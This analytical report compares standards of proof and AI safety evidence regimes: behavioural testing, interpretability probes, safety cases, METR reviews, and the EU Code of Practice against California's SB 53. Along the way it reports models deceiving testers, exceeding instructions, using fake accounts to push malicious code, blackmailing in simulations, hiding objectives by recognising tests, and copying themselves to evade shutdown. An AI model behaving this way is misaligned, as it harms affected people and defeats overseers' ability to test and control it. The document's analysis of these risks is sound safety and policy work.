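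They all read about Mr Arnold, who said that he had lent his old friend Mr Graf 20,000 francs in cash, without a contract or a receipt. Graf agreed that he had asked for a loan but denied receiving one. His bank statement showed a deposit of exactly that amount on the day of the alleged loan. He said the money came from another lender, whom he refused to name. In one version, Arnold sued to get his money back, and in the other, Graf sued for a declaration that he owed nothing.

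Schweizer measured the threshold in three ways. The simplest was to ask the court members how convinced a judge has to be under the standard of full conviction. The median answer was 91%, which agrees with the textbooks, but judges know what the textbooks recommend and may only have been repeating their training. Court members who had granted the claim in front of them named almost the same threshold, on average, as those who had rejected it.

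He also worked out what their threshold ought to be, given how bad they thought each mistake was. At a court seminar in Berne, 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officials correctly filled in a paper questionnaire. They imagined having 100,000 francs to spend on preventing any of the four possible outcomes of a loan dispute: an order to pay or a refusal, when there had or hadn't been a loan. Thirty-four of them split the money equally between preventing the two kinds of mistake. Putting the average amounts into the cost formula gives a threshold of 51%. Only one person's answers would have justified a threshold close to 90%.

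The most informative method compared people's convictions with their decisions. In the online questionnaire, each person used a slider from 0 to 100% to show how likely they thought the plaintiff's story was to be true, and decided whether to grant the claim. Schweizer fitted a curve that gives the chance of granting the claim at each level of conviction. When Arnold sued for his money, that chance reached 50% at a conviction of only 63%. The court members didn't differ significantly from the German public, and the order of the two tasks made no difference.

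An earlier study used a similar story with trial lawyers in Israel, where courts apply the "more likely than not" standard, and put their threshold at 70%. If anything, the Israeli lawyers seem to have been slightly harder to convince than the Swiss, even though their official standard is lower.

The 63% figure is the level of conviction at which a randomly chosen participant is as likely to grant the claim as to reject it. Individual thresholds could differ, with some people at 50% and others at 80%. The court members who ordered Graf to pay were on average 84% convinced that he owed the money. The estimate also pools court members with the public. Schweizer's published coefficients imply about 65% for the court members alone, although the difference from the public could well be chance. He left out 24 people whose answers seemed inconsistent, such as those who granted a claim they thought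 less than 50% likely to be true. Including them would lower the pooled figure to roughly 59%, so their exclusion didn't produce the gap between 63% and 91%.

The other version of the story, in which Graf sued for a declaration that he owed nothing, fits Schweizer's conclusion less well. The threshold there came out at 86%, fairly close to the textbook standard. The estimate is very uncertain because only three court members granted the claim, and Schweizer has no fully convincing explanation for it. But a defender of the official account of Swiss law could reasonably ask why the payment claim should be the typical case.

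This was also a survey about one imaginary loan. The volunteers didn't have to face the parties, write reasons or worry about an appeal, and any of these might make a judge more cautious. Judges also don't normally express conviction on a slider. Someone who would feel fully convinced in court might mark 75% on a screen, and Engel could say that the slider doesn't capture what conviction is. That objection is weaker because the same people used the same kind of slider to translate "full conviction" into a percentage, and their median answer was 91%. The survey is decent evidence that Swiss judges decide ordinary payment claims well below the threshold they state, but much weaker evidence for any exact number or for what they do in other kinds of case.

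### Wording and practice

Schweizer suggests that people may have a natural threshold that the official standard hardly affects. Engel describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. He and Andreas Glöckner gave two groups the same evidence from a mock trial, but told one to convict on the preponderance of the evidence and the other to convict only beyond a reasonable doubt. People given the stricter instruction generally had to think guilt more probable before convicting, although a few convicted at disturbingly low probabilities. Because both groups saw the same evidence, the experiment is a better test of the effect of wording than a comparison of Swiss judges with Israeli lawyers.

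The same wording can also be applied differently in practice. Engel cites estimates that "beyond a reasonable doubt" means anywhere from 51% to 91% certainty. Redmayne (1999), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, found conflicting interpretations of the balance of probabilities in the case law, even though that standard looks simpler.

All four combinations of wording and practice are therefore possible. The staircase example in the table is invented, and the others come from the research above.

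| | Similar practice | Different practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wording** | Two towns require that a step sag less than 2 millimetres under a load of 300 kilograms, and their inspectors use the same gauge | People who apply "beyond a reasonable doubt" take it to mean anything from 51% to 91% certainty |
| **Different wording** | Swiss court members under "full conviction" and Israeli lawyers under "more likely than not" have estimated thresholds of 63% and 70% | Participants in a mock trial convict at lower probabilities under "preponderance of the evidence" than under "beyond a reasonable doubt" |

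A mapper who reads only the two texts can tell whether the wording matches, but not whether the requirements demand the same evidence. If one AI framework requires a developer to "demonstrate" safety and another requires it to "provide confidence" in safety, reviewers may accept the same file for both. The American state laws that share California's wording could still differ in practice.

Two readers have less room to disagree about measurable terms, such as millimetres and kilograms, than about words such as "convinced". They can still disagree, since somebody has to decide which step to load and whether the gauge works. To find out how far their reviewers diverge, regulators could borrow Engel's design by giving the same safety file to reviewers from two agencies, asking each group to apply its own rules, and comparing what they accept. They would also benefit from following Schweizer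 and recording the reviewers' decisions as well as asking them how strict they are.

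## What evidence can show that a model is safe and aligned

Testing can provide strong evidence about a model's error rates but very little about its aims. If two frameworks both require test results, but one uses them to support a claim about error rates and the other a claim about aims, the same results can be ample for the first and nearly worthless for the second.

A model is safe, in the usual sense, if its risks are acceptably low. It is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend. Nobody can test either property directly, so developers break each into narrower claims.

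### Four kinds of safety claim

The table sorts these claims by how well behavioural evaluation can support them. Behavioural evaluation means testing a model by its outputs and actions, without examining its internal workings.

| Claim | Example | Support from behavioural evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a capability | It can break into a computer network | Very strong, because one genuine success is enough |
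| A rate is below some bound | It gives a wrong dosage in fewer than 1% of answers | Strong, if the tests resemble real use |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | It can't help a novice make a biological weapon | Moderate, because testers may have failed to bring the capability out |
| The model has no hidden objective | It isn't pursuing an aim that it conceals | Weak |

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported on an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake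 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Forty-three runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the model can do such things and sometimes will.

Supporting a claim about a failure rate takes more tests and a little arithmetic. Suppose Alder, the developer with the careful records, has a model that passes all 400 tests. If the model's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so Alder can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. If Alder has retrained the model to pass these 400 tests, they are no longer a random sample, and Alder needs new ones.

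It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability, but it may also fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools, or didn't notice that it was holding back on purpose. A test also has to be hard enough for the model to fail it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models now score too close to the top for the tests to show the limits of their abilities.

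Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort claims in a similar way. They consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a capability is present or to bound bias and robustness, but insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. When the claim is that a model lacks a capability, they accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits but not for the claim that the model couldn't contribute to a catastrophe.

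### Why a clean test record is weak evidence about hidden objectives

Imagine two models. The honest one does what its developer intends, and the concealing one has an objective of its own.

1. The concealing model can tell when someone is testing it, and has learned that developers retrain or withhold models that misbehave in tests.
2. It therefore behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and pursues its own objective at other times.
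3. The honest model also behaves well in tests, so the two models leave the same record.
4. A record supports a claim only if that record would have been less likely had the claim been false. A clean record is just as likely from either model, so it gives no reason to think that a model is the honest one.

Real models may recognise some tests and miss others, which leaves a clean record with some value. An invented example shows how much. Suppose Alder starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective. An honest model would pass all 400 tests. A concealing model that didn't recognise them would slip up in 1% of them, so its chance of passing all 400 would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If *c* is the overall chance that a concealing model passes every test, then after a clean record the probability of a hidden objective is

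0.1 × *c* / (0.1 × *c* + 0.9).

| Chance that a concealing model recognises the tests | *c* | Probability of a hidden objective after 400 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50.9% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the middle row, Alder could run 4,000 tests instead of 400 and the probability of a hidden objective would only fall from 5.4% to 5.3%. Making the tests harder to recognise would help much more. If the chance of recognition dropped from 50% to 10%, the original 400 tests would bring the probability down to about 1.3%. But nobody knows the real chance of recognition for any current model, and a developer that guesses too low will be too confident.

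A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces and distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The Mythos 5 incident also led to a dispute about this. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested is the reason. The test results are consistent with both explanations.

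Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators accept test-based evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand much better how those products fail than how AI models do, and that physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. An aircraft also can't detect whether a flight is a test. Ordinary testing breaks down when a product can detect it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests, and they passed for years until researchers measured the exhaust on the road. This suggests that monitoring an AI model in real use can reveal what a laboratory test misses, but a developer that waits for real use to reveal a hidden objective may learn of it too late.

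### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, both of Lexsi Labs, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it reproducibly under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. The claim in the letter from Rowan, the developer that deleted its test outputs, is fragile because nobody can check it. Alder's records are easy to check, but if Alder offered them as proof that its model has no hidden objective, that claim would be fragile for the second reason.

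They then ask how much access an outside checker would need, using a scale from an earlier paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. With "behavioural" access, the lowest level, the checker can only query the model and observe its outputs. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents, "grey-box" access adds some view of the model's internal activity, and "white-box" access adds the full model, its training data and its training process. A fifth level, "state-embedded", covers checks by a government with special legal powers.

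The "audit gap" is the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence an instrument accepts and the access outside checkers can routinely get. Seth and Sankarapu based their measure of routine access on the voluntary agreements that four evaluators, including AISI and METR, had with developers in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is green if checkers already have enough access, amber if a negotiated arrangement could close the gap, and red if checkers would need access they don't have at any scale.

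They coded 21 instruments, of which 17 came from governments and international bodies in 13 jurisdictions. The other four were included for comparison, among them a vetoed Californian bill and the companies' own safety frameworks. They coded 16 instruments amber and three red, split AI Verify between green and amber, and gave a UN resolution no colour.

| Instrument | Access presumed by the accepted evidence | Colour |
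|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 | Documents, with some grey-box access | Red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Behavioural tests and documents | Amber |
| California SB 53 | Behavioural tests and documents | Red |
| AI Verify | Behavioural tests | Green and amber |

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but the article doesn't define how accurate an interpretation has to be or how anyone would check. A developer could supply a heat map of the words that seemed to influence an answer. Seth and Sankarapu think this would satisfy a permissive reading of the Act, although such a map is poor evidence of what the model computed.

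They treat AI Verify as the best example because tests can support most of its claims, such as robustness to specified inputs. The amber half covers claims about hidden objectives and deception, which its tools don't measure. This description is fair to the testing tools but generous to AI Verify as a whole, because most of its safety checks can be met with documents such as policies, which an outsider can't rerun like a test.

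### How far the coding of SB 53 holds up

SB 53 and Article 55 assume the same access, but one is red and the other amber, so something other than access must be affecting the colours. The amber rows also suggest this, because eight of them accept behavioural evidence alone, which outside checkers can already get, so they should be green under the stated rule.

The colours seem to show whether the evidence an instrument accepts could support the strongest claim that Seth and Sankarapu read into it. This is useful to measure, but the result depends heavily on how they read each text. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text, though these included SB 53 and AI Verify.

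The paper's explanation of the SB 53 row is an example of this reading. It describes the explicit requirement as publishing a report on the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and promptly reporting serious incidents. It reasonably infers that this presumes a developer can characterise those risks well enough for the report to be meaningful. By the end, however, the explanation includes "absence of hidden objectives" among the claims that the statute "requires". A diagram in the paper goes further, placing SB 53 at grey-box access and beyond, while the table places it at behavioural tests and documents.

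A developer can fulfill a duty to disclose its assessment without proving that the model is safe. For example, it could truthfully report that it had looked for hidden objectives and couldn't rule them out. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the audit gap remains, and that lawmakers may have left the gap on purpose, since regulators often require a sound process when nobody can verify the outcome. They also wrongly say that the law has no civil penalties.

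They tested how sensitive their findings were by changing the colours of five disputable amber rows, and found that a gap remained for the most serious claims. But in every test they kept the assumption that the instruments make such claims at all, which is the part most open to dispute.

The red rating for SB 53 is therefore an interpretation of the law, and lawyers could reasonably reject it. It is more convincing as a warning to readers. Behavioural tests and documents can't establish that a model has no hidden objective, so a hospital would be wrong to treat a developer's published risk report as proof of this, and the developer may never have claimed it.

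### Evidence from inside the model

If a concealing model and an honest one behave identically in tests, the difference must be internal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations, and Seth and Sankarapu want this kind of evidence to supplement behavioural tests.

One of the simpler tools is a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect something such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These are good results, but if only one response in a thousand were deceptive, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Among 100,000 responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 999 honest ones. The researchers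 also knew which responses were deceptive when they tested the probes, and nobody knows this about a model whose objectives are in question.

In another experiment, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, teams tried to find an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model. Teams with interpretability tools and access to the training data did considerably better than a team with neither. This shows that outsiders with enough access can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the losing team also lacked the data.

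Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects when the relevant behaviour is called for;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones produce the behaviour;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An outside checker would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment, compare the results with minimum thresholds set beforehand, and publish them even if the analysis failed. The researchers proposing this think that probes and smaller experiments are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that the full set of analyses is not yet feasible on the largest models.

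Requiring three kinds of evidence is sensible, because any one of them could mislead. But the trial would accept only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which a checker can test on a fixed set of examples. The proposal's example is refusing to help make biological weapons. "The model has no hidden objective" is the hardest claim in the table and doesn't obviously fit that form, so even a successful trial might do little to help establish it.

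Interpretability tools have a mixed record. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate concepts, are more ambitious than linear probes, but Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the simpler probes did better on practical tasks. They also describe a shift at Google DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer models towards more modest uses of interpretability, with Anthropic as the main exception among the largest developers. The successful teams in the hidden-objective experiment had access that outside checkers don't normally get, including to the model's parameters and internal activity.

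For now, developers can't reliably supply internal evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, even if a framework demands it. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree. If trials of internal evidence fail, they would rather have governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support than accept a weaker substitute for that evidence.

### How a safety case connects evidence to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes relevant facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

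A folder of test results lacks an argument. Suppose Alder offers the hospital 400 clean tests as evidence that nobody there could talk the model into switching off its monitoring. To link the tests to that claim, Alder has to argue that its testers tried the methods users would try, that they were at least as persistent as users would be, and that the model behaves in the hospital as it does in tests. Once Alder writes these premises down, the hospital's engineers can question each one. They might accept the premise about methods after reading the test records, doubt the one about persistence, and realise that the last has no evidence behind it.

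Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that a model is no worse than some baseline. A company that builds on another company's model may also end up with a safety case for a system it no longer runs, because the model can change without notice.

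These problems make safety claims difficult to compare across organisations. Lee and colleagues point out that one team's "robustness claim" may differ a good deal from another's. Baselines also differ. A model that is no worse than its predecessor and one that is no worse than a trained nurse have both passed a comparison, but the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital buying one. Lee and colleagues propose a common classification of claims, arguments and evidence. This would help people notice such differences, although two regulators could use the same labels and still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

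In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the field isn't ready to verify safety cases. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She thinks outside investigators should spend less effort on verifying safety cases and more on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own opinions.

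Her argument applies most strongly to the last claim in the table, about hidden objectives. There are established methods for checking a claim about error rates, and a structured case makes that work easier. For hidden objectives, a structured case mainly shows which premises nobody can yet test. That is useful, but a regulator could assume the argument is well supported because it is well organised.

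### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains something close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developers didn't intend, breaks the argument into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that it is "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. Others are about whether safeguards would prevent harm if a model were misaligned.

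The "very unlikely" claim rests on four supporting claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they are reasonably independent. If earlier models seemed fine because they too recognised the tests, the experience with those models and the current test results could be misleading for the same reason.

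METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's report supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

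These judgements are compatible, since the reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In the table's terms, they relied on the claim that the models lacked a dangerous capability, which tests can support moderately well, and not on the claim that the models had no hidden objective.

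The reason a model was judged safe matters when someone wants to apply that judgment to a later model. If the model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, that reason weakens with every improvement in capability. A customer who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic could easily apply the agreement to next year's model, even though it is less likely to hold there.

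The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism. If Anthropic's methods would have rated the risk "low" even if it were moderate, that rating is weak evidence, just as a clean record is weak evidence when a model recognises tests. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

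METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed Anthropic's argument and didn't test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had before judged a report's conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.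 A regulator would therefore have passed the report if it required only a correct conclusion, but would have sent it back if it required Anthropic to demonstrate that conclusion.

Outsiders can't always examine the better evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's proposal was meant to reduce this kind of dependence, but commercial secrecy will probably limit how far anyone can carry it out.

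### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

METR's reviews affected what outsiders could believe about Anthropic's models, while OpenAI used safety evidence in September 2026 to decide to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help, so its tendency to exceed its instructions was particularly awkward.

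Behavioural tests worked well here because they only had to show that a problem existed. A model that deceives its testers is capable of deception, and OpenAI didn't need to examine its internal workings to know that. The decision is also fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a safety problem that prevents it from launching a product.

OpenAI still controlled almost every part of the evidence demand. It ran the tests, judged the results and set the safety standard, including how much deception was too much. Another developer with a looser standard could have released a model with the same results and truthfully said that it met that standard.

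A pass would also have been weaker evidence than this failure. If OpenAI retrains a model until it no longer deceives anyone in these tests, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to recognise the tests. To tell which, OpenAI would need tests that the model hasn't encountered in training and can't easily recognise, and an outsider would need to know that OpenAI had used them.

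## Risk reports compared: the EU code and California's law

Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must report on the model's most serious risks, including the risk that people lose control of it. California's SB 53 requires much the same of the large developers it covers. Any crosswalk would put these two duties on one row, so a reader could easily conclude that one report would satisfy both.

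The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. The developer justifies why the model's risks are acceptable in a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the developer publishes a transparency report summarising the risk assessments it made under its own safety framework. The two reports differ in almost every part of the evidence demand, beginning with the claim.

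### Which models and which risks

California's threshold for training computation is ten times the EU's. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, between the two thresholds, would have to give the EU a report if it released the model there, but would have no obligations under California's law. A company that passes California's computing threshold but not its revenue threshold must publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. The Code has no revenue threshold, though smaller companies may give less detail.

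The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced ones.

Both reports cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories of the Code must also assess harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations, and look for further risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. California's law has no equivalent requirements, but it covers a model that autonomously does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An EU report would probably cover some of this conduct under loss of control.

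The Code and California's law also treat loss of control differently. Suppose Alder, the developer with the careful records, finds that its model could copy itself to an outside server and run there for a week, ignoring every instruction to stop. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which clearly covers this case. California's law counts evading control only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale set by its definition of catastrophic risk, such as more than fifty deaths. If Alder concludes that the copy couldn't do that much harm, it would still have to discuss the risk under the Code, but might not have to summarise it under California's law.

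### How the developer must test

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluation results to be accurate in the test setting, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as a malicious user could, and reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose. They also need relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix treats at least twenty business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well.

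The Model Report then has to include the relevant results, a description of how the testers obtained them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Rowan, the developer that deleted its test outputs every Friday, could not supply the required five.

SB 53 has no equivalent to Appendix 3. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses third parties, and must summarise in its transparency report the assessments, their results and the extent of any outside involvement. Suppose Rowan is large enough for these duties to apply, and its framework states that three engineers will question each new model for two days. A truthful summary of that testing would seem to satisfy the reporting clause. The law relies on public scrutiny, and the summary would let readers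 see how limited the testing was. Before the bill passed, an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as taking a "very light-touch approach" that used transparency to achieve safety.

The Code also leaves a lot to judgement, because much of Appendix 3 depends on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) supplies a detailed checklist for a different part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. A similar checklist for Appendix 3 would make it much easier to judge whether a set of tests is good enough.

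### What the evidence has to establish

A Model Report must give a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including a safety margin for problems such as tests that missed an ability or safeguards that users might get around. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the developer can't determine that the risks are acceptable, it has committed not to proceed until it has reduced them.

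The developer chooses the criteria for "acceptable", much as each organisation sets its own tolerance under NIST's Measure 2.6. For each of the Code's four main risks, however, the developer must also define measurable levels, including at least one the model has not reached, and explain why relying on those levels keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office can dispute that explanation, but it has no number to hold the developer to because the Code accepts risk estimates as imprecise as "moderate".

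A Californian transparency report does not have to include such a conclusion. A developer could report that its assessments had found a serious catastrophic risk, release the model the same day, and still comply with the reporting clause, which requires only a summary. The release might, however, violate the developer's own framework if the framework rules out releasing such a model.

The developer produces most of the evidence under both regimes, but the consequences of inconclusive evidence differ. A Code signatory that can't justify a release should hold the model back. In California, the attorney general would have to sue and would normally have to prove that the developer had violated a duty.

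### Who reads the reports

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. It can also request further documents, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the developer must keep for at least ten years. The office has few people to read all this. Before it gained its full powers in August 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafting chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

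Anyone can read a Californian transparency report, but no official has a duty to review it. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The Code also requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could argue that publication isn't necessary in its case, which it couldn't do under SB 53.

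If each regime gets a score for justification and then one for public disclosure, the result looks like the hospital and the bank that wanted different tests of Alder's model:

EU = (1, 0), California = (0, 1).

The two demands are incomparable, so meeting one can't guarantee meeting the other.

### Timing and penalties

Both reports are due by the time the developer releases the model, and neither regime makes the developer wait for approval. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to fifteen business days late if the developer sends the justification for release without delay.

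After a model's release, the EU code and California's law require different things. Suppose Rowan's model causes a serious accident and Alder's works in much the same way. Under the EU code, Alder must update its Model Report if the accident materially undermines the justification for its own model. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. California's law requires a new transparency report only when Alder releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one.

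California requires more reporting than the EU code on models used inside the company. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every quarter. These summaries are confidential, so California's regime isn't wholly public. The EU code's Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models, but the developer doesn't have to write one until it brings the model to market.

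California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for failures under the AI Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million.

### What Alder would lack with only one report

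Suppose Alder is covered by both regimes and has prepared for only one of them.

| | Has the EU report, needs for California | Has the California report, needs for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Any risk of autonomous violence, theft or extortion that the EU report left out | Harmful manipulation, and a search for other systemic risks |
| Tests | Usually nothing new | Tests that meet Appendix 3, normally with outside evaluators |
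| Conclusion | A summary of what it did to follow its published framework | A justification that the risks are acceptable |
| Readers | A public version, with basic facts such as supported languages and a way to contact the company | An unredacted version for the AI Office |
| Afterwards | Regular summaries of internal-use assessments | Updates when the justification weakens, and usually every six months |

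Alder can complete most of the California column with a few weeks of writing and some difficult conversations about what to make public. The EU column could take months. If Alder's testers never had access to the version without safeguards, Alder will have to run the tests again, because editing the report can't supply the missing evidence.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets a developer skip some of this work by comparing a new model with an older one, called a safe reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

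The new model qualifies for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the model scores no higher on simple benchmarks of ability (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and no known differences could materially increase the risk. The developer then needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates.

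This is a sensible way to avoid testing a slightly smaller version of a well-studied model from scratch. It works less well for loss of control, where a model's tendencies matter as much as its capabilities. Two models can have identical benchmark scores even if one deceives its users much more often. The last condition would exclude the more deceptive model only if the developer knew about the deception or had other reasonable grounds to suspect a greater risk, which might not be the case if it hadn't looked very hard.

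SB 53 has no such exemption. If Alder releases a slightly weaker version of last year's model as a new frontier model, it may be able to skip publishing a summary in the EU, but it still has to publish a transparency report in California.

### Clauses that define an acceptable substitute

Both regimes contain clauses that allow one thing to stand in for another, and neither goes as far as accepting the other's report.

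Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as METR quotes it, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Like a cheese exporter under the WTO's food safety agreement, the developer has to make its case to the authority that applies the rule. It has to show that it meets the Act's duties, but it doesn't have to match the Code measure by measure. It could submit its Californian report as part of that case. But the Act requires it to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and a summary of weak tests would not show that it had done so adequately.

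In practice, the AI Office may judge even developers that refused to sign the Code against it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from those requests that the office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI developers and has seen the process from their side, but this is one reading.

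CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a developer that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. But the Code itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The two statements are compatible if evidence can overturn the assumption.

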